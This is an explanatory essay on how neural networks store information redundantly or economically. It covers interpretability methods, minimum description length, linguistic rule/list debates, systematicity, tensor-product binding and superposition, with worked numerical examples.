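# Redundant and Economical Representations in Learned Models, and Whether Interpretations of Them Agree

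## Background: how a network holds information and how researchers look inside

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the program's errors on examples. Researchers who study trained networks want to know what a network has learned and how it represents what it has learned, since two networks can behave the same way but represent information differently.

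Two networks can draw the same symmetric face, identical at every pixel, but store it differently. Each takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so running the network on every position produces the whole picture. The first network stores only half of the face. Early in its computation, it replaces the pixel's horizontal position with the pixel's distance from the middle line, so a point on the left cheek and its mirror image on the right go through the same steps from then on. This representation is economical because the network stores the information once, in a short form, and reuses it. The second network has separate steps for the left and right halves, which makes its representation redundant because it stores the same information twice.

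An observer can't tell the two networks apart from their drawings, which are identical in every pixel, but changing a number inside each network may reveal the difference. A change that widens the left eye in the first network will usually widen the right eye too, while in the second it may leave the right eye alone. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a contrast of this kind when they varied single numbers inside two networks that draw the same skull. The difference matters to anyone who wants to edit the network, train it further, or state what information it holds, but not to someone who only wants the picture.

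### Weights, activations and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, also called parameters. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new activations for every input.

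Training usually works by gradient descent. The weights start at random values. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and calculus gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss. Training moves every weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process many times. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for the two face networks and does not favor either one.

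Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks each weight slightly towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if a low loss requires it. This does not necessarily favour storing information once rather than in several copies. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1. The squares of the weights, which standard weight decay penalizes, add up to 2. If the neuron is copied and both outgoing weights are halved, the output is the same but the squares add up to 2.5, so the penalty is higher. However, a ReLU neuron also gives the same result if its incoming weight shrinks by some factor and its outgoing weight grows by that factor. If all four weights are set to about 0.71, the pair still produces the original output and the squares add up to 2 again, so weight decay favours neither one neuron nor two.

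*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how much freedom a very simple network, with two layers of weights and no ReLU, has in its hidden activity. If x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights, the hidden activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden activations but not the output. The paper describes every setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible error. Among these, if the network must also be robust to noise in its weights, or have the smallest sum of squared weights, the training data alone determine how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs. The second condition is the closest the analysis comes to weight decay. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't narrow the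 choice to one pattern of hidden activity.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The single neuron and the rescaled pair above give identical similarities, so this kind of measure can't be used to tell how many copies there are.

Nobody has fully described the set of solutions for networks with ReLUs, but the same freedom is easy to demonstrate. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images, laid out as a picture, resembled two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. In another test they duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights, which leaves the output exactly unchanged on any input. The two networks performed differently only when the researchers added noise to the weights. The error on test images then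 rose faster in the network with duplicated neurons, although the copies averaged out part of the noise. Observing a network's outputs, however many there are, therefore isn't enough to determine how it stores information.

### The parts of a language model

Much of the research on this question concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers.

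*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the account of this process that most later work uses. It centres on the residual stream, a running sum kept for each token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP back to it.

An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's, and each layer has several heads that run in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Its neurons are much like those described above, and they are usually the ones researchers mean when they speak of a language model's neurons. After the last layer, a table of weights converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

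Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, completes "226 – 68 =" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found a neuron in layer 24 that is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. When active, it raises the logits of the number tokens in that range. These include the correct answer, 158, but this neuron alone does not distinguish it from nearby numbers.

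### What is stored and what is active

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes such a neuron as adding a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The vector is part of the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The activation exists only while the model runs, and it determines how much of the vector is added for that input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes the division more generally, with activations representing information and weights reading, transforming and writing it.

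Researchers use the word "representation" in two senses. Kumar and colleagues write that a network encodes its representations in its connection weights. For Braun and colleagues, a representation is the hidden activity that an input produces. Both usages are valid, but a claim about redundancy can be true in one sense and false in the other.

When one layer computes an answer and adds it to the residual stream, the answer stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A researcher may then find the same answer at a dozen successive layers even though a single set of weights produced it, so the activity is redundant but the storage isn't. The second face network is the opposite case. It stores two halves, but only one of them is useful for any given pixel, so a researcher who studies a handful of pixels from the left cheek will find one mechanism and miss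 the other.

A network's activations can also contain patterns that its weights do not use. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes a model that receives two numbers, x and y. In the data, the pairs lie along a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. Anyone who analyses the activations will find the curve and may take it for something the model has learned. The essay calls such patterns features of the activations, as opposed to features of the model. One commenter replied that researchers can often separate the two by altering the pattern during a run and checking whether the output changes as expected. This is a reasonable way to check a single suspicious pattern, but it helps less with finding the model's own features, which was the essay's main concern.

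### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations without changing them. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer to an arithmetic prompt out of 1,000 candidates. The probes were accurate only at the last token position, and only from layer 16 onwards. The activations there therefore contain the answer, but a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses that information.

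To learn what a model uses, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they switch off a part, either by setting its activity to zero or by replacing that activity with its average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a part's activity with activity from another run. In the subtraction case, the team first ran a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the activity. They then ran "226 – 68 =" and swapped in the saved activity of a single attention head or MLP. If this makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable, that part carries information the answer depends on. The team found that this was true of very few heads but most of the MLPs.

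The parts of a network that matter for a task make up the circuit for that task. To test a proposed circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. On a scale where 0 means that every part is ablated and 1 is the intact model, the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B scored 0.96. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test both faithfulness and completeness, for which they ablate the circuit itself and check whether the behaviour collapses. If the model stores information redundantly, a circuit may pass the first test and fail the second, because the circuit can do the task alone but a second copy outside it can too.

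Researchers disagree about which units a circuit should be made of. Single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which led many researchers to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In 2026 opinion began to move back towards neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for how the model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of dictionary features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are units of computation that people can describe concisely. The choice of unit matters for redundancy because many neurons may together produce what looks like one feature in a learned dictionary.

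Some newer tools do not analyse individual units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The AI company Anthropic, where they work, used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing networks completely, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

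All of these tools work on activations, so they work best on what is active. A smaller line of research decomposes the weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into simple pieces that add up to the original. They trained the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any given input and the others can be removed in any combination without harming the output. To make this a hard test, they searched for the combinations most likely to harm the output.

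The problem with this approach is that the same table of weights can be split into pieces in many ways. Cao and colleagues narrow the choice by tying each piece to a feature in the model's activity. They have applied their method to individual weight tables in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. Tying pieces to features makes them easier to interpret, but it also makes the results depend on the inputs again. If none of the analysed texts activates a stored mechanism, there is no activity to tie a piece to.

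## Economical storage: rules, lists and description length

A network that stores half a face holds less than one that stores both halves, but "less" needs a unit. Information theory supplies the bit, along with a way of counting that charges for a rule and for whatever the rule gets wrong. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the fact that the number of digits it takes to write down a series of measurements depends on the model one assumes to have produced them. Rissanen proposed choosing the model that makes the whole description shortest. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle, or MDL. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimize is

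L(rule) + L(data given rule)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and the second is the number needed to recover the data once the rule is known. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the trade-off with curves through a set of points. A straight line takes few bits to state but misses most of the points, and each miss takes more bits to correct. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can always pass through all n points, leaving nothing to correct, but its many coefficients take many bits to state. A curve of intermediate complexity usually gives the shortest total.

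### A table of 9,409 sums

Addition modulo 97, a task that small networks can learn, can be stored as a list of answers or as a rule. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and subtract 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, and each answer is one of 97 numbers, which takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, to store. The full list takes about 62,100 bits if the answers are in a fixed order, so that the questions don't have to be stored. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder needs a few hundred bits, say 500.

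Suppose that some entries break the rule. Each exception takes 19.8 bits to record, 13.2 to identify which of the 9,409 entries it is and 6.6 to give its answer. With k exceptions, the rule and its exceptions take 500 + 19.8k bits, while the list still needs 62,100. The list is shorter only when there are more than about 3,100 exceptions, or a third of the table.

That threshold depends on how the exceptions are encoded, even for the same table. Another method puts a one-bit flag on every entry to mark whether the rule holds there. The flags take 9,409 bits however many exceptions there are, but each exception then adds only its 6.6-bit answer, so the list is shorter only beyond about 7,900 exceptions.

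Grünwald treats the choice of code as the main weakness of the two-part version, particularly for L(rule), because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. One response is to use the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data. For any two general-purpose programming languages, these lengths differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. However, no program can find the shortest program for every set of data, and with little data the constant may be larger than the differences being compared. The modular table is large enough that the choice of language has little effect. If a poorly suited language needed 2,000 bits for the rule instead of 500, the threshold under the first method would fall only from about 3,100 exceptions to about 3,000. For a rule that covers a dozen cases, the choice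 of language could determine whether the rule is shorter than a list of the cases.

### Few bits, one mechanism, little work

People call a system economical when it stores few bits, reuses one mechanism, or needs little computation for each answer. A system often has some of these properties but not others.

If a network contains a hundred copies of one neuron, a good code can describe them as one neuron plus an instruction to repeat it, which adds only a few bits. The network still has a hundred working parts and can lose one without much harm. A telephone directory, by contrast, hardly compresses because its numbers follow no pattern, but a whole office can use a single copy. The half-face network has a short description and uses the same steps for both cheeks, so it is economical in both respects.

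A rule that takes little storage may need a lot of computation. Grünwald notes that a program can generate the digits of π, and its size is fixed apart from the few bits that state how many digits to print. Reaching the millionth digit may require the program to work through a long series. A table of the first million digits takes about 3.3 million bits, but finding the digit takes one lookup. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can't use a short rule to produce an answer within one token if the rule needs more successive steps than the layers allow. Even then, a memorized answer may be available at once.

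### Description length for a trained network

The description length of a network is harder to measure than that of a program because the network's rule is spread over its weights. A two-part code has to round every weight to some precision, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the choice of precision changes the result. The code also needs a prior, which states in advance which weights are likely, because likely weights get short codes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that universal two-part codes exist and that their shortest descriptions agree up to an additive constant, as shortest programs in different programming languages do. The main requirement is that the class of models can express any computation.

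Yang and colleagues avoid writing down the weights by using a prequential code, whose length grows with the prediction errors made during learning. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a set of images, and both already have the images, the untrained network and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels, and both train the network on it. She then encodes the second block using the trained network's predictions, so labels the network gives high probability take few bits. They retrain on both blocks and continue until Bob has all the labels. He can then rebuild the final network, although Alice never sent its weights.

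The regret is the total length of this transmission minus the length the labels would have had if encoded with the final network. It is used in place of L(rule). Yang and colleagues prove that when the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a code based on how those weights would vary if the labels varied. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs, the regret had correlations of 0.9 or higher with how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images.

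An upper bound can be loose, though. Suppose a network guesses blindly until it has seen 30 percent of the modular table and then gets everything right. The regret is about 18,600 bits, 37 times the length of the 500-bit rule, because it includes the bits needed to encode all the entries the network saw before it could predict the rest. The regret also depends only on predictions, so two training runs that make the same predictions at every stage have the same regret, even if one ends with a single mechanism and the other with ten.

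### Words in the mental dictionary

Linguists argued about rules and lists long before anyone looked for either in a language model. An English speaker knows that *decision* is related to *decide*. A grammar can list both words, or it can list only *decide* and derive *decision* from it by a rule. Bloomfield held an extreme version of the second view in 1933, when he called the lexicon "an appendix of the grammar, a list of basic irregularities" (quoted in *lexicon vs grammar*).

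Jackendoff's 1975 paper *Morphological and Semantic Regularities in the Lexicon* compared two ways of treating pairs such as *decide* and *decision*. In the impoverished-entry theory, *decide* has a complete entry and *decision* an incomplete one, which a rule fills in when the word enters a sentence. In the full-entry theory, both entries are complete, and the rule is used only to measure how much information the lexicon contains, not to build sentences. Each new word adds the information that it exists, any information that no rule predicts, and the information needed to refer to the rule. The predictable part of its entry is stored but adds nothing to the total.

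Jackendoff favoured full entries, partly because they need no base word for nouns such as *aggression* and *fission*. These nouns look as if they come from verbs, but his paper treats those verbs as missing from English. If the entry for *fission* is incomplete, the linguist must invent a verb *fiss* to complete it and stipulate that speakers can't use that verb. The alternative is to choose an existing related word as the base, but there is no reason to choose *aggression* over *aggressive* or *aggressor*.

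The amount of information needed to refer to a rule depends on how regular the rule is. *Refuse* gives *refusal* but not *refusion*, while *confuse* gives *confusion* but not *confusal*, so a learner has to learn which ending each verb takes. Jackendoff therefore calculates this amount by multiplying the information the rule predicts by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the rule applies almost everywhere it could and close to 1 if it seldom does. Exceptions increase the information needed for the regular cases too, as the one-bit flags did in the modular table.

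Measuring the information in a whole lexicon is harder, because the amount each word adds depends on which related words are already there. Jackendoff therefore uses the order of adding words that gives the smallest total, but ten words alone can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Lichte (2015), in *Komplexität im Lexikon*, a set of lecture slides on Jackendoff's paper, criticizes this dependence on the best order and the lack of any limit on what can count as a redundancy rule. The proposal still separates the size of a lexicon from the amount of independent information in it, which are easy to confuse, and a full-entry lexicon can be large while containing little independent information.

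In 1987 Langacker coined the term "rule/list fallacy" for the belief that speakers either generate a form by rule or store it, but never both. In *The Rule Controversy* (1990), he proposes instead that speakers know familiar expressions such as *jar lid* and *door knob* as well as the pattern these share, which he calls a schema. Speakers need not discard the expressions once they have learned the schema.

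Langacker describes the activity of a neural network as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Using *jar lid* puts the network in a small region of that space, and the schema is the larger region that contains all such compounds, not one more item on the list. Every use of a compound strengthens connections that make the whole region easier to reach. Because the rule and its examples share connections, copies are hard to count.

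Haspelmath (2008), in *Rule-List Fallacy*, an email to a linguistics discussion list, agreed with a colleague that one seldom knows whether a speaker used a rule or a list on a given occasion. Only a clear overgeneralization, such as a child's *goed*, rules out plain recall. Even then the cause may be a "gang effect", in which many similar stored words lead the speaker to the new form. In the same discussion Haspelmath wrote that the fallacy runs only from finding a rule to concluding that speakers don't also store the same forms as a list. Haspelmath added that linguists who think speakers need no rules are, strictly speaking, defending the null hypothesis, but would have to do much more to convince their colleagues, almost all of whom find that they need rules for their work.

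The words of a language often can't settle whether a form should be listed or derived by rule. Bermúdez-Otero (2010), in *The architecture of grammar and the division of labour in exponence*, discusses the Spanish verb *beber* ("to drink"), which keeps its *e* in *bebedor* ("drinker") but has an *i* in *bebible* ("drinkable"). A linguist can list two stems, or list one and change its vowel by rule, and each analysis has several versions. Bermúdez-Otero concludes that the facts of Spanish alone aren't enough to choose between grammars that generate the same forms.

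In the later *Relational Morphology*, Jackendoff and Audring (2020) use a single schema, the English plural, both to explain how people produce new plurals such as *wugs* and to link the stored idiom *raining cats and dogs* to ordinary plurals. Other schemas only link stored words. For example, *darken*, *widen* and *sharpen* share a pattern, but English speakers don't accept *louden*.

### The past-tense dispute

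The English past tense became the best-known test of these ideas because it has a very general pattern and a set of exceptions. Jackendoff (1997), in *What's in the Lexicon?*, calls regular inflection productive because anyone who knows the verb knows the inflected form. Irregular inflection is only semiproductive because a speaker also has to know whether the form exists. Children often say *went* at first, later say *goed*, and eventually return to *went*. A natural explanation is that they memorize a few verbs, discover the rule, apply it too widely and then learn the exceptions.

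In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) showed that a network could go through similar stages without an explicit rule. Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units, which encoded short stretches of sound, with one table of adjustable weights between them. They trained it on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. For a time it overregularized verbs it had previously got right. The same weights handled regular verbs like *walk* and irregular verbs like *sing*. Their premise was that lawful behaviour can come from many small associations, in which case a linguist's rule summarizes the behaviour but is not part of the mechanism.

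Pinker and Prince (1988) replied in *On Language and Connectionism*. They accepted that memory for irregular verbs may work by association, which would explain families such as *sing–sang* and *ring–rang*. But they assumed that the regular past tense is a separate operation that applies to anything in the category "verb", whatever it sounds like. Their best objection was that a verb's sound doesn't determine its past tense. *Ring* and *wring* sound the same but become *rang* and *wrung*. A baseball player "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun *fly*. A network that receives only sounds can't distinguish these cases. Pinker and Prince also traced the network's childlike errors to the sudden jump from ten training verbs to 420, and found odd outputs such as *membled* as the past tense of *mail*.

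Some of these faults are specific to one small network, not to the approach. If the input includes meaning as well as sound, *ring* and *wring* have different inputs without an added rule. The best objection to Pinker and Prince is that some verbs fall near the border between their two mechanisms. *Kept*, *slept* and *said* are irregular, but they end in the same *t* or *d* sound as regular past tenses. A single set of associations accounts for this overlap easily, while a rule with a separate memory for exceptions needs some further explanation. Description length doesn't clearly favour either side. A rule plus a list of exceptions is short, but exceptions in families such as *sing–sang* resemble each other, and a code that exploits the resemblances can be shorter still.

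The 1986 network is a poor guide to what current models can learn. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that training on strings of words doesn't confine a model to surface statistics, and that language models represent hierarchical sentence structure. They describe two experiments on turning statements into questions. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design that reads words one at a time, learned a shortcut based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and those models learned the hierarchical pattern. The examples alone therefore don't determine which generalization a network will learn.

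### Learning with room to spare

Many theories of learning assume that storage is scarce and that a learner has to discard details to find a pattern. Dubova and Sloman question this in *Excess Capacity Learning* (2026), a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They call a learner's capacity constrained if it is too small to hold every detail of past experience, sufficient if it is just enough, and excess if it is more than enough. They claim that a learner with excess capacity can memorize individual experiences and still generalize.

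The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning, inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026) gives the example of someone who eats a bad burger. A constrained learner keeps only a general liking for burgers. A learner with excess capacity also remembers the restaurant and the day of the week, and the day may be useful if it indicates which chef is working.

In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Dubova and Sloman (2023) illustrate the point with twenty noisy measurements of a cubic curve. A straight line misses the bends. A polynomial of degree 20 passes through every point but swings wildly between them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 also passes through every point, yet stays fairly close to the true curve in between. Dubova and Sloman acknowledge that a cubic would be the best model, but reply that learners rarely know the right form in advance. They also note that excess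 capacity sometimes makes predictions very unreliable, and that limited evidence suggests it hinders prediction beyond the range of the data.

This example doesn't refute MDL, because the degree-1,000 curve has no short description. The curve reproduces all the noise, so any complete description of it must include the noise in some form. That description can still be shorter than a list of the 1,001 coefficients, because the twenty points and the fitting procedure determine them all. The example shows that a learner can store far more than the rule and still predict well, not that it has found a shorter description.

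Dubova and Sloman find signs of both kinds of storage in people. People respond faster and more accurately to items they have seen before, which suggests they keep the instances. They also quickly recognize the average member of a category even if they have never seen it, which suggests they form a summary too. When people work out a rule for sorting objects, they often produce one with redundant conditions. But people also routinely forget, and their senses discard much of the incoming detail. The 2023 paper suggests that compression and expansion may occur at different stages of processing.

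This leaves open whether the extra detail goes into one representation or several. Shtulman (2026), in *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?*, a commentary on the target article, uses the sun as an example. People watch it cross the sky every day, and at school they learn that the earth orbits it. Shtulman thinks most people keep two representations, one for each view. If so, the everyday details support a rival set of answers rather than making the scientific representation more robust.

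The main evidence comes from conflict between those answers. In one kind of experiment, people judge statements as true or false as quickly as they can. "The moon orbits the earth" is true on both the intuitive and the scientific view, while "the earth orbits the sun" is true only on the scientific one. People are slower and less accurate on the second statement, and Shtulman cites similar conflicts in many other areas of knowledge. The delay is good evidence that two answers compete, but weaker evidence that they are stored separately, since a single representation that includes both how the sky looks from the ground and what people learned in school could also produce competing answers.

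## Symbols, distributed codes and superposition

In 1988, Pinker and Prince replied to the past-tense network, and Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a broader objection to neural networks as models of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units with weighted connections. They defended the older classical view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that the mind resembles a digital computer processing a symbolic language. Supporters of both views accept that minds contain representations, but they disagree about whether thoughts must have parts, as sentences have words. Classicists hold that they must, and call the system of parts a "language of thought".

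### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and built an argument on it:

1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody seems able to think one of these thoughts but not the other.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of how the mind works should explain why it happens, not merely allow it.
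3. The classical view explains it. A thought has separate parts for John, for loving and for the girl, and its meaning depends on the parts and their arrangement. Anyone who has the parts and can arrange them can have both thoughts.
4. Units and connections alone don't explain it. An engineer can wire a network that represents one of the thoughts as easily as a network that represents both.
5. A network could contain symbols with parts, and operations that depend on how the parts are arranged. It would then be systematic, but only because it implements a classical system, as a chip runs a program.

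*Systematicity redux* presents the conclusion as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a language of thought, they have no alternative to the classical view.

The argument is also about economical storage. Suppose someone can think of any of 100 people loving any other. A list of complete thoughts needs 9,900 entries, while a system with parts needs 100 names, one entry for loving and one way of combining them. Likewise, a system with parts can use a single rule to infer P from any statement of the form "P and Q", while a network with one unit for each whole statement needs a separate connection for each inference. But someone with a complete list would behave just as systematically as someone with the parts. Systematic behaviour is therefore evidence for economical storage only if a complete list would be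 an unlikely accident.

The third premise has a gap, because symbols with parts don't guarantee systematicity. A programmer can write a symbolic grammar that accepts "John" as a subject but never as an object. Classicists must also assume that the rules treat all names alike. If they can assume this, connectionists can make an assumption about how a network learns. The fourth premise has a similar gap, because the fact that some networks are unsystematic doesn't show that every kind of network is systematic only by luck.

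Current language models handle both sentences about John and the girl, although nobody built a symbolic grammar into them. So a trained network can behave systematically, but a classicist can still argue that training has produced a language of thought inside the network.

### Binding a name to a role

Two years before the systematicity argument, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described distributed representations as an alternative to giving every concept its own unit. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. Similar concepts can have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to others. In their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too.

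If a network adds up the patterns for John, loving and the girl, the total is the same for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so it doesn't record who loves whom. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists dismissed the challenge of explaining the supposed regularities of thought because they thought those regularities were spurious, while Smolensky took it seriously and tried to build non-classical models that met it.

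Smolensky's method, the tensor product, gives a vector to each role as well as to each name, or "filler". A small example can leave out the verb and use these vectors:

- John = (1, 2) and the girl = (3, 1)
- lover = (0.6, 0.8) and loved = (0.8, −0.6)

To bind John to the role of lover, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers. This gives a table with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). Binding the girl to the role of loved gives the rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The sum of the two tables represents "John loves the girl":

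(3, −1)
(2, 1)

"The girl loves John" gives a different table, with the rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4).

To find the lover in the first table, the network multiplies each row by the lover vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which together make John's vector, (1, 2). The same steps with the loved vector give (3, 1), the girl's vector. The recovery is exact because the role vectors are at right angles, which cancels out the other filler, and have length 1, which keeps the answer at the right scale. If the role vectors were at any other angle, the answer for the lover would include some of the girl's vector.

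All four numbers in the table depend on both people, so no unit stands for John. But the network uses the same pattern for John whether he is the lover or the loved. The disadvantage is that binding makes representations larger. If each role has ten numbers, binding a filler to a role multiplies the filler's size by ten, and putting the sentence inside another sentence multiplies it by ten again.

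Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a classical symbol actually contains its parts, while a tensor product only allows a system to recover them, and a part that isn't there can't cause anything. One could reply that a language of thought doesn't need to lay its parts side by side, but then Smolensky's network is itself a language of thought, which is the other half of the dilemma. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the models proposed by then, including Smolensky's, met the challenge. The answer depends largely on how strictly one defines "part". With either a strict or a loose definition, the network needs only one pattern for each name.

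### Distributed does not mean redundant

Whether a code is local or distributed does not determine whether it is economical or redundant. A code that spreads a concept over many neurons may still have no redundancy. The table shows four ways to represent eight animals with neurons that are either on or off.

| | Economical | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Eight neurons, one for each animal. If a neuron fails, its animal no longer activates anything. | Sixteen neurons, two for each animal. If a neuron fails, its twin still responds. |
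| **Distributed** | Three neurons, with a different on-off pattern for each animal. If a neuron fails, the eight animals become four pairs that the network can't tell apart. | Seven neurons, with patterns in which any two animals differ at four neurons. If any three neurons fail, all eight patterns are still different. |

The seven-neuron code keeps the original three neurons and adds four. Three of the new neurons each take input from a different pair of the originals, and the fourth takes input from all three. Each new neuron is on when an odd number of its inputs are on.

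"Economical" here means that the network represents each animal once, not that it uses the fewest neurons. The economical local code has eight neurons, while the redundant distributed code has seven.

Connectionists often credited distributed codes with "graceful degradation", meaning that damage to a few units makes everything slightly worse instead of wiping out one concept. Distribution alone doesn't guarantee this. In the three-neuron code, losing one neuron badly affects all eight animals. A network that represents eight animals with a thousand neurons may well degrade gracefully, because it has many more neurons than it needs.

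### More features than neurons

Researchers encountered distributed codes in trained networks when they tried to interpret single neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many understandable neurons in an image model, including a circle detector that the network assembles from curves. Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

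If every neuron stood for one feature, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes that a network can represent more if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap a little.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, *cat*, *car* and *clock*. Their directions can be 120 degrees apart:

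- cat = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- clock = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activity of the two neurons is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only a cat is present, the activity is (1, 0). The sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values.

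If a cat and a car are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network detects the right features, but at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the activity is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Such errors are called interference.

Interference matters little if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If three features are each independently present in 5 percent of images, two or more occur together in only about 0.7 percent of them. If each is present in half of the images, that figure rises to 50 percent, and the code is nearly useless.

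Directions 120 degrees apart overlap a lot, but larger networks have room for more features with less overlap. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.03, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. If 20 other features are active, the typical error in reading one feature is about 0.14. The number of directions whose overlaps all stay below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

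Superposition is an economical distributed code. The network represents each feature once and has no spare neuron. If the second neuron in the example fails, *car* and *clock* both become (−0.5, 0) and no later layer can distinguish them. The code is compact but hard to read, because neither neuron stands for a single feature. The first is positive for *cat* and negative for the other two, while the second is positive for *car* and negative for *clock*. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes a simpler case, the antipodal pair, in which one neuron encodes two opposing concepts.

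A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, one as (0.7, 0.7) and the other as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. A rotation would give each feature its own neuron.

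*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates three claims that people often conflate: networks represent features as directions, there are more of these directions than dimensions, and each direction has a meaning people can understand by itself. According to the essay, many features are directions, but probably not all of them. It adds that a direction could hold something like a program's loop counter, which has a clear job but is hard to describe in terms of the program's input or output.

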